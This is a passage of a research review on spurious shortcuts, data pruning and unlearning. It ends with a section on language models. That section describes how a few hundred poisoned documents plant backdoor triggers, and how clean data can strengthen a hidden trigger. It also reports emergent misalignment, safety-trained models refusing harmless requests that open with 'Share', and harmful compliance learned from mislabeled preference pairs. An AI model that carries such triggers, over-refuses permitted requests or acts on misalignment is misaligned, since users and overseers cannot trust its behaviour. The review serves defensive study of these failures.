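An asterisk marks a network whose average accuracy was more than 10 points below that of the network trained on the random subset. Such a network has failed at the overall task, so its worst-group accuracy is weak evidence about the shortcut. Keeping the middle 40% of UrbanCars-C caused the same kind of failure. The Waterbirds and CelebA results don't have this problem.

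The hardest subset did better than the easiest on eight of the ten datasets, and better than the random one on six. On Waterbirds, the number of conflicting examples probably explains the difference. A 40% subset with equal classes has 959 birds of each type. A random subset of that size contains about 96 conflicting examples, or 5%. The hardest subset can contain all 240 conflicting examples in the dataset, which would be 12.5% of the subset, and the easiest may contain hardly any.

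CelebA is the clear exception, possibly because of how Dharmasiri and colleagues balanced the classes. Only about 15% of the people in CelebA have blond hair, too few to fill half of a 40% subset, so under the balancing rule every such subset includes all of them, including all 1,387 blond men. The subsets differ only in which dark-haired people they include. The hardest of these are probably people whose hair is almost blond. A network trained on them will tend not to label people blond, which lowers accuracy most for blond men. A network trained with only the easiest dark-haired people would label doubtful hair blond. That would raise accuracy for blond men but lower it for other people, and average accuracy was indeed lower, at 88.0% compared with 94.9%. The reversal may therefore have more to do with where the network separates blond from dark hair than with its reliance on gender.

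The easiest examples also lost their advantage over random ones when Dharmasiri and colleagues kept 60% of CelebA. The easiest subset scored 71.7%, the random one 73.3% and the hardest 61.1%. CelebA results seem noisy, since a random subset with balanced groups scored 71.1% at the smaller size and 56.7% at the larger one.

Even the 60% subsets leave out two fifths of the data, so none of these subsets tests the removal of a few examples. A further experiment, by Dharmasiri and colleagues, comes closer to Mulchandani and Kim's claim because it holds the proportions fixed. They took the same number of examples from each group of Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C, but chose either the hardest, the easiest or random ones. All three subsets had the same link between shortcut and label. In small subsets, choosing the hardest examples gave worst-group accuracy lower than or similar to that of the other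 two methods.

This supports the idea that hard examples do harm when the proportions are equal. It doesn't show that the harm comes through the shortcut, because a network that has seen only obscure birds may simply be worse at recognising birds. Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that skipping the hardest 3% of examples improved hard subsets that had failed badly at very small sizes. Skipping them strengthened the link between shortcut and label, yet worst-group accuracy rose. Mislabeled or very unusual examples may harm a network whether or not they carry the shortcut.

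### Which examples are the hard ones?

The two groups of researchers agree more than their advice suggests, because "hard" refers to different examples in different datasets. Suppose the core feature adds 2 to the score for the correct label when the animal is clear, and subtracts 1 when the animal is obscure enough to look like the other one. A strong shortcut adds 3 on an aligned example and subtracts 3 on a conflicting one, while a weak shortcut adds or subtracts 0.3. The table gives the residual, the probability the network assigns to the wrong label.

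| Example | Strong shortcut | Weak shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Clear animal, aligned | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Obscure animal, aligned | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Clear animal, conflicting | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Obscure animal, conflicting | 0.98 | 0.79 |

With the weak shortcut, pruning the examples with the largest residuals removes the obscure animals, including the aligned ones that push the network towards the shortcut. With the strong shortcut, the same rule first removes the conflicting examples, which are the only ones that push against the shortcut. The obscure aligned animals, which Mulchandani and Kim consider responsible, stay in the training set because the shortcut has made their residuals small.

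Fazla and Hashemi prove a version of this for very wide networks. Their condition for learning the shortcut first is $\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$, where $\alpha$ is the share of aligned examples. When it holds, the expected margin is positive on every aligned example and negative on every conflicting one for a period at the start of training, no matter how clear the animal is. During this period, the loss is below $\log 2$, the loss of a coin flip, on all the aligned examples and above it on all the conflicting ones, so a score that rises with the loss, such as EL2N, will rank the conflicting examples as harder.

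The condition also roughly explains why eyeglasses count as a weak shortcut. If we treat the absence of glasses as the shortcut for women, the aligned examples are men with glasses and women without. With the numbers in the paper's appendix, $\alpha$ is 75%, so glasses must be more than twice as strong a feature as the face. If only 10% of the men wear glasses, $\alpha$ is 55% and glasses must be more than ten times as strong. On Waterbirds, where $\alpha$ is 95%, the background only has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the bird.

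Pruning the hardest examples without knowing the shortcut is safe only if the shortcut is weak, and it's difficult to know how strong an unknown shortcut is. Mulchandani and Kim would reply that existing methods can detect strong shortcuts. But a dataset can contain both a strong shortcut and a weak one, and pruning to remove the weak one could then make the strong one worse. Their tests couldn't reveal this danger because the training data had few or no examples contradicting the shortcut for pruning to remove by mistake. No woman in the CelebA training set wore glasses, and they had chosen dog sled images with as little snow and scenery as possible.

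### Scoring the core feature and the shortcut separately

A score that measures core difficulty alone would avoid the problem, and Fazla and Hashemi try to construct one without group labels. They train two networks in turn:

1. The shortcut network trains on all the data, and after each epoch every example gets the weight $\exp(-\text{loss}/\text{median loss})$. An example with the median loss has a weight of 0.37, and one with ten times the median loss has a weight of 0.00005. The network thus concentrates on what it learned first, which is usually the shortcut.
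2. The core network trains on the same data. As in Bayat and colleagues' memorization-aware training, it adds the logarithm of the other network's probabilities to its own scores, so conflicting examples push hardest on it.

An example's average loss during the shortcut network's training measures how hard its shortcut is, and its average loss during the core network's training measures how hard its core feature is.

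To check the scores, Fazla and Hashemi trained another network on Waterbirds with the backgrounds removed. For the 100 birds with the highest core scores, those scores and the new network's losses had a cosine similarity of 0.918. This is encouraging but less impressive than it sounds, because lists of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity. It is about 0.75 for two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1.

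The method then chooses a subset of the data, starting with the examples that have a high shortcut score, since these are mostly the conflicting ones. It fills the remaining places with examples whose core feature is easy. It leaves out the aligned examples with a hard core feature, the ones Mulchandani and Kim blame. In very small subsets, easy examples alone would be too similar to each other, so the method samples evenly across all levels of core difficulty instead.

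The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks trained on all the data and on different 10% subsets.

| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | Hardest 10% by EL2N | Random 10%, balanced groups | Fazla and Hashemi's 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 88.1% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Coloured MNIST | 56.6% | 1.8% | 52.7% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 35.2% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
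| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 51.1% | 28.5% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds, training on a tenth of the data gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.91%, compared with 81.15% for all of it, although average accuracy fell from 97.97% to 92.83%. This shows that good worst-group accuracy doesn't require most of the training set. However, a random subset with balanced groups did just as well, so the improvement doesn't depend on which photographs the method chose within each group. A tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 photographs, and the dataset has 240 conflicting ones, so a method that finds most of them produces a nearly balanced subset almost automatically.

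The results on coloured MNIST and MetaShift are better than those of balanced random subsets, which suggests that the choice of examples matters there. MetaShift is the clearer case, because the results of the balanced subsets on coloured MNIST varied by about 14 points between runs.

Random removal can also work well on its own. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025), in *DRoP*, decide how many examples to keep from each class by looking at a first network's mistakes on validation data. Classes with more mistakes keep more examples, and within each class the choice is random. If overall density $d$ is the share of the dataset to keep and $r_k$ is the accuracy on class $k$, the share kept from that class is

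$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1 - r_k)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the total come out right. Take two classes of equal size with accuracies of 95% and 80%. To halve the dataset, DRoP would keep 20% of the easier class and 80% of the harder one.

Vysogorets and colleagues explain the effect with two bell-shaped classes on a line, one narrow and one wide. The boundary with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. Randomly thinning the narrow class to half the size of the wide one changes the proportions without distorting the shape of either class, and moves the boundary to where both errors are 9.1%. Pruning the most typical members of both classes leaves the boundary almost where it was, even though it also removes more of the narrow class.

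When DRoP was used to halve CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy on the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, and average accuracy fell by less than 6 points. On Waterbirds, DRoP improved worst-group accuracy about as much as several more complicated methods that use all the data, though the paper acknowledges that this test was a small part of the study. The results still show that removing many ordinary examples at random can produce large improvements, so a rise in worst-group accuracy after pruning doesn't by itself show that the removed examples were unusually harmful.

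### Deleting examples after training

All of these studies removed the examples and then trained a new network. When training requires a lot of computation, removing the examples' effect from the existing network would require less. Yang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with the patterns they had added to a few training images. Incremental retraining continues training the existing network on the remaining data. Group influence functions estimate how the weights would have differed without the examples and change them accordingly. Neither method was effective, even though Yang and colleagues knew exactly which images carried the pattern.

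The earlier linear model suggests why continuing to train doesn't help. After the carriers are gone, no remaining example changes the shortcut's weight. Only weight decay reduces it, and that can be very slow. With the settings Mulchandani and Kim used for CIFAR-10, weight decay would take about 90 epochs to halve such a weight at the highest learning rate, and almost 9,000 epochs at the final one. A new network doesn't have this problem because it starts without the shortcut.

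Influence functions fail in the linear model because they underestimate the effect of removing several carriers together. In the earlier example with ten carriers, a correction based on their estimate would leave nearly two thirds of the shortcut's weight. Yang and colleagues mention other deletion methods with mathematical guarantees, but these don't extend to the kind of loss deep networks have.

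A network can also pass the usual tests after unlearning and still contain a shortcut that is easy to bring back. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, look for such shortcuts in the features that reach a network's last layer. On Waterbirds, for example, their test works as follows:

1. Average the features of waterbirds on land and of waterbirds on water, and take the difference. This gives a direction that represents the background within the class. Part of the direction that separates waterbirds from landbirds is removed first, so that the test doesn't simply change the bird.
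2. Skip the class if the two groups hardly differ along this direction or if either has fewer than 20 examples.
3. For each test photograph, triple the distance from the class average along this direction and leave everything else unchanged.
4. Pass the altered features to the network's original last layer and measure worst-group accuracy again.

If the last layer no longer uses the background, exaggerating it should make little difference.

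Lu and Ji adapted four unlearning methods, which normally make a network forget particular examples or classes, to suppress the shortcut. They compared these with a network retrained on balanced groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after the test for hair colour in CelebA and dog size (small or big) in SpuCoDogs. The shortcut in SpuCoDogs is whether the dog is indoors or outdoors.

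| Method | CelebA before | CelebA after | SpuCoDogs before | SpuCoDogs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 13.9% | 33.4% | 2.0% |
| New training on balanced groups | 80.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Adapted NegGrad+ | 81.8% | 46.1% | 70.6% | 34.4% |
| Adapted SCRUB | 57.2% | 24.4% | 55.8% | 10.0% |
| Adapted SalUn | 82.8% | 53.9% | 68.0% | 23.6% |
| Adapted SSD | 81.1% | 33.3% | 64.6% | 43.6% |

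On CelebA, three of the unlearned networks looked slightly better than the newly trained one before the test but were 24 to 45 points worse after it. They also made more of the errors that the shortcut would cause. Accuracy hardly changed when Lu and Ji exaggerated a random direction by the same factor, so the drop isn't just a reaction to altered features.

Group DRO and DFR, which aren't unlearning methods, had the same weakness. Their worst-group accuracy fell by about 24 points each on CelebA, although they held up better on SpuCoDogs. DFR retrains only the last layer, so it can reduce a network's use of the background without removing the background from the features. After all of these methods, simple classifiers trained on the features could still detect the shortcut about as well as they could after ordinary training.

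The test exaggerates the shortcut far beyond what most real photographs would show, so a large drop doesn't mean that the network will fail in ordinary use. The result on CelebA also depends strongly on how much of the label direction is removed in the first step. The average drop for the methods tested was 38.7 points with none of it removed, 32.2 with half removed (the default), and 1.9 with all of it removed. Some sensitivity is expected, because the last layer can respond only to changes in the directions it uses, but the size of the drop depends partly on the correction chosen. A network that passes may still contain a shortcut that a different, non-linear change would reveal.

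Lu and Ji's newly trained network was also trained on balanced groups, so its stability doesn't show that removing a few hard examples would be enough. Nobody seems to have run this test on a network trained without the hardest men in eyeglasses. If that network still uses the glasses but gives more weight to facial features, exaggerating the glasses should bring many of the errors back.

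## Does the same hold for large language models?

A large language model is a network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Developers usually pretrain it on general text, much of it from the web, then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen set of examples to teach it to follow instructions or refuse dangerous ones. Shortcuts can enter at either stage. Researchers have thoroughly tested only one of the three claims, that a few examples are enough, and they did so with planted shortcuts. The evidence on the other two comes from a handful of recent fine-tuning experiments.

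### A near-constant number of documents

The largest test is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of data was 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish among the ordinary documents. They trained 72 models, with three random seeds for each setting.

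They measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of 50 meant a noticeable breakdown. With 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack required a fixed share of the training tokens, the largest model would have needed about twenty times as many documents as the smallest.

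The larger models in this comparison were also trained on more data, so two effects could have cancelled out. Larger models may learn from fewer triggered examples, while more clean data may dilute those examples. Souly and colleagues therefore trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual data, and got similar results. They then fine-tuned existing models on 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of triggered examples mattered far more than their share of the data. In one experiment, the trigger made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German. According to the formula they fitted to those results, increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of triggered examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth.

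The earlier linear model predicts this, because examples without the phrase don't affect the phrase's weight, however many there are. It doesn't predict that 100 documents would be too few, when one to three images could be enough for a small image classifier. A language model also has to learn to detect the phrase and produce the new behaviour, which may take a minimum number of training steps.

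Further training on clean data weakened the planted link, and in one fine-tuning experiment it fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. The linear model doesn't allow for this, but in a language model the clean examples presumably change some of the weights that the response to the trigger depends on.

### When clean data strengthens the link

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can also have the opposite effect. In their simplest case, they fine-tuned a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, all with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as sevens. After they added 9,000 clean, correctly labeled images of the digits 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%.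 Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead gave 6.2%, so the amount of data doesn't explain the increase.

Without the clean images, every 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the fine-tuning set has the label "7", so the network can fit them partly by changing how it responds to the core feature, the shapes of those digits. The clean images prevent this, so the patch is the only shared feature that can explain the label. The residuals of the marked images then stay large until the network uses the patch, which makes these images hard examples even though the images themselves have not changed.

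Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from the output of a copy of itself. Each request for a list included the same person's name. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists whose requests included other names or no name, the model answered in German on 72% of test questions that contained the original name and on none of the others. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps as the larger set still had no effect.

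They explain this with a ridge regression that has one input for the task and one for the trigger. The share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

$n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of marked and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean tasks resemble the marked ones. The penalty acts like $a$ extra examples against using the task input and $c$ against using the trigger. The task is a much larger feature than a trigger such as a name, so $a$ is much smaller than $c$, and a model trained only on marked examples associates the trait with the task. Clarke and colleagues chose $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ for illustration. With these values and 5,000 marked examples, $L$ is 0.03 without clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 closely matching clean examples, and 0.76 with 100,000.

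As clean data become plentiful, the last term vanishes and $L$ depends only on $n_p$. This may reconcile the two studies. Souly and colleagues' models always had plenty of ordinary text without the trigger, and when the researchers taught a model to drop its refusals, they included an equal number of similar requests that it should still refuse. This data already provided the contrast, so more clean data made little difference. With only 250 marked examples and the same constants, the formula gives an $L$ of at most 0.14, however much clean data there is. The formula doesn't cover every case, since another model learned to answer in German from 50,000 marked lists alone.

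The same 5,000 lists had no visible effect in one training set and a large effect in another, which complicates the claim that some examples matter more than others. A ranking of examples by influence is therefore valid only for the training set it was computed on.

### What carries over to natural shortcuts

People who plant a trigger choose a distinctive one. It almost never occurs in the rest of the data, and no example contradicts it. Natural shortcuts usually lack at least one of these advantages. A word that often opens harmful requests, for example, will also open some harmless ones.

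The linear formula shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose 250 examples out of a million link a word to some behaviour, and take the word's size as 1. If the word occurs nowhere else, its weight reaches the ceiling. If it also occurs in 1% of the other examples, unrelated to the behaviour, those roughly 10,000 examples reduce the weight to $250/10{,}250$, or 2.4% of the ceiling. With ten times as much data, the same weight would require ten times as many linked examples, so the share of linked examples matters again.

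The near-constant number is therefore most likely to hold for accidental features that are rare, uniform and never contradicted, such as an odd template that only one supplier of training data uses. Even for these features, the figure of 250 shouldn't carry over, because it is specific to one trigger and one behaviour.

### Refusals that depend on the opening word

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found a naturally occurring shortcut in the safety training of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The paper examined a widely used fine-tuning set that pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with ordinary answers. One common question word opened more than 80% of the harmless requests, and the word "share" opened only harmful ones.

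They reworded test requests so that only the opening suggested the other type of request, and tested a 7-billion-parameter model before and after safety training. The last row is for a model trained by unlearning, a method that disrupts the model's internal representation of harmful material without using refusals as labels.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | After rewording | Harmless requests refused | After rewording |
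|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Ordinary safety training | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Unlearning | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

The refusals are the clearer evidence. Opening a harmless request with "Share" had no effect on the original model but made the safety-trained one refuse nearly every time. The rise in harmful answers is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues tried three rewordings of each request and counted a success if any of them worked. Rewording also raised the original model's rate of harmful answers, by 26 points. However, rewordings without the telltale opening word still didn't work on the safety-trained model, so that word must account for much of the rise.

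Unlearning made the model depend much less on the opening word, but the unlearned model gave irrelevant answers to 94% of the harmful requests, so it was safe mostly because it had stopped responding sensibly to them.

This shortcut fits the usual explanation, that a network learns a feature because most examples of a type carry it. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a few of the requests were responsible for the shortcut. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) doesn't test the role of a few examples either. It covers models that report an object because its usual background is in the image, and its method trains them on sets of images that separate objects from backgrounds.

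### A trait that runs through the data

Fine-tuning data can also have an unwanted trait in common, such as a political slant. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for such traits in the total change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. They assume that each example's gradient is the sum of two parts:

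$$g_i = \alpha_i A_S + g_i^T$$

The trait part has the same direction $A_S$ in every example and varies only in size $\alpha_i$. The task part $g_i^T$ is spread over many directions, because a task such as giving financial advice covers many subjects. Summed over thousands of examples, the trait part should therefore dominate the largest single direction of change. If the average task gradient is a fifth as large as the trait gradient and is spread evenly over 25 directions, their theorem implies that the direction found has a similarity of at least 0.92 with the true one, apart from sampling noise.

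Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once to find this direction, discards the result, and fine-tunes again while subtracting that direction from every gradient. In one test, they trained a model on 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, 2,385 of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 0.397 with GRASP. Both kinds of training made the financial advice worse. A judge model rated its substance at 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.99 after GRASP.

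GRASP worked better on a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned to write insecure code. This training can cause emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow bad task also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Among coherent replies, 4.0% were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning and none were misaligned with GRASP. The model trained with GRASP still wrote insecure code in 92.3% of tests, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

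The method assumes that every example pushes the model towards the trait. A few examples could still drive most of the effect, because the sizes $\alpha_i$ of these pushes can differ, and a handful of very large ones would produce the same overall direction. Measuring each example's gradient along the direction that GRASP finds would show how concentrated the push is, and would take little compute.

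### Removing a small part of the data

Two studies from 2026 removed selected fine-tuning examples and retrained the models. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released its training data. In its last stage of training, the model learned from 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one marked as better. Afterwards, it sometimes complied with harmful requests that it otherwise refused if they included a harmless formatting instruction, a behaviour nobody had deliberately trained into it.

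They ranked the pairs in three ways: by comparing gradients, by comparing the model's internal activations on the two answers, and by asking another language model how much more toxic the preferred answer is. The table gives the rate of harmful answers after they removed the top-ranked pairs and retrained the 7-billion-parameter version. The rate was 7.6% with nothing removed.

| Pairs removed | Share of data | Random | Gradients | Activations | Toxicity |
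|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.8% | 6.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| 12,000 | 3.2% | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| 30,000 | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 3.6% |

Removing less than 1% of the data halved the behaviour, which is the best evidence so far that a small part of a real training set can have a large effect on a language model. Removing ten times as many pairs didn't eliminate the behaviour. The reported confidence intervals account only for the choice of test prompts, so differences of about a point between methods may come from variation between training runs.

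Most of the top pairs had a harmful request, a preferred answer that complied, and a rejected answer that refused. Their labels were wrong, as may also be true of some of the hardest CIFAR-10 images. Training on such pairs directly increases compliance, so removing them should reduce it with or without a formatting instruction. The experiment therefore identifies a source of the compliance but doesn't explain why it came to depend on formatting.

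Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples, chosen by estimated influence or at random, and retrained twelve times for each setting. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Random removal barely changed it.

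The evidence for the three claims differs in this dataset. A random 5% of the advice, or 295 examples, was enough to produce as much misalignment as the whole set. The choice of examples also mattered: training on the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. But removing the 1,180 most influential examples lowered the rate by only 5 points, because the remaining examples were more than enough to teach the behaviour.

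Which examples mattered most also depended on the model. Influence scores from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, while scores from different models agreed much less and sometimes were negatively correlated.

### Do hard examples matter most?

Nobody seems to have tested this for a shortcut in a large generative model. Mulchandani and Kim's experiment with hard and easy sentence pairs used BERT, which is small by current standards, and used it only to choose between three labels.

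Paulo and colleagues come closest to testing this. They also ranked the bad advice by training loss and removed the examples at either end. The ranking did little or nothing to predict misalignment on any of their three datasets. The most influential advice tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, which doesn't suggest that obscure examples did the most harm. But the loss on a long answer depends on its wording as well as its content, so it is a poor measure of core difficulty. Emergent misalignment is also a broad change in behaviour, with no single feature, like a collar or an opening word, that the model could use as a shortcut.

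Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, argue that examples which encourage shortcuts in reasoning tasks are hard to detect with the usual measures because they lower the training loss efficiently. They instead look for gradients that do little to improve validation performance and are concentrated on the tokens of the final answer. Their argument agrees with the image experiments on strong shortcuts, where the shortcut makes aligned examples look easy. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies a different question, how the difficulty and amount of fine-tuning data jointly affect learning and generalization.

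Chen and colleagues' safety data would suit a direct test. An experimenter could take the harmful requests that open with "Share", remove that word, and measure how hard it is for the model to recognize each request as harmful. They could then delete the hardest tenth of these requests from the training set, retrain the model, and count how many harmless requests opening with "Share" it still refuses. For comparison, they could delete the easiest tenth or a random tenth instead. Before deleting anything, people would need to check the labels of the hardest requests.
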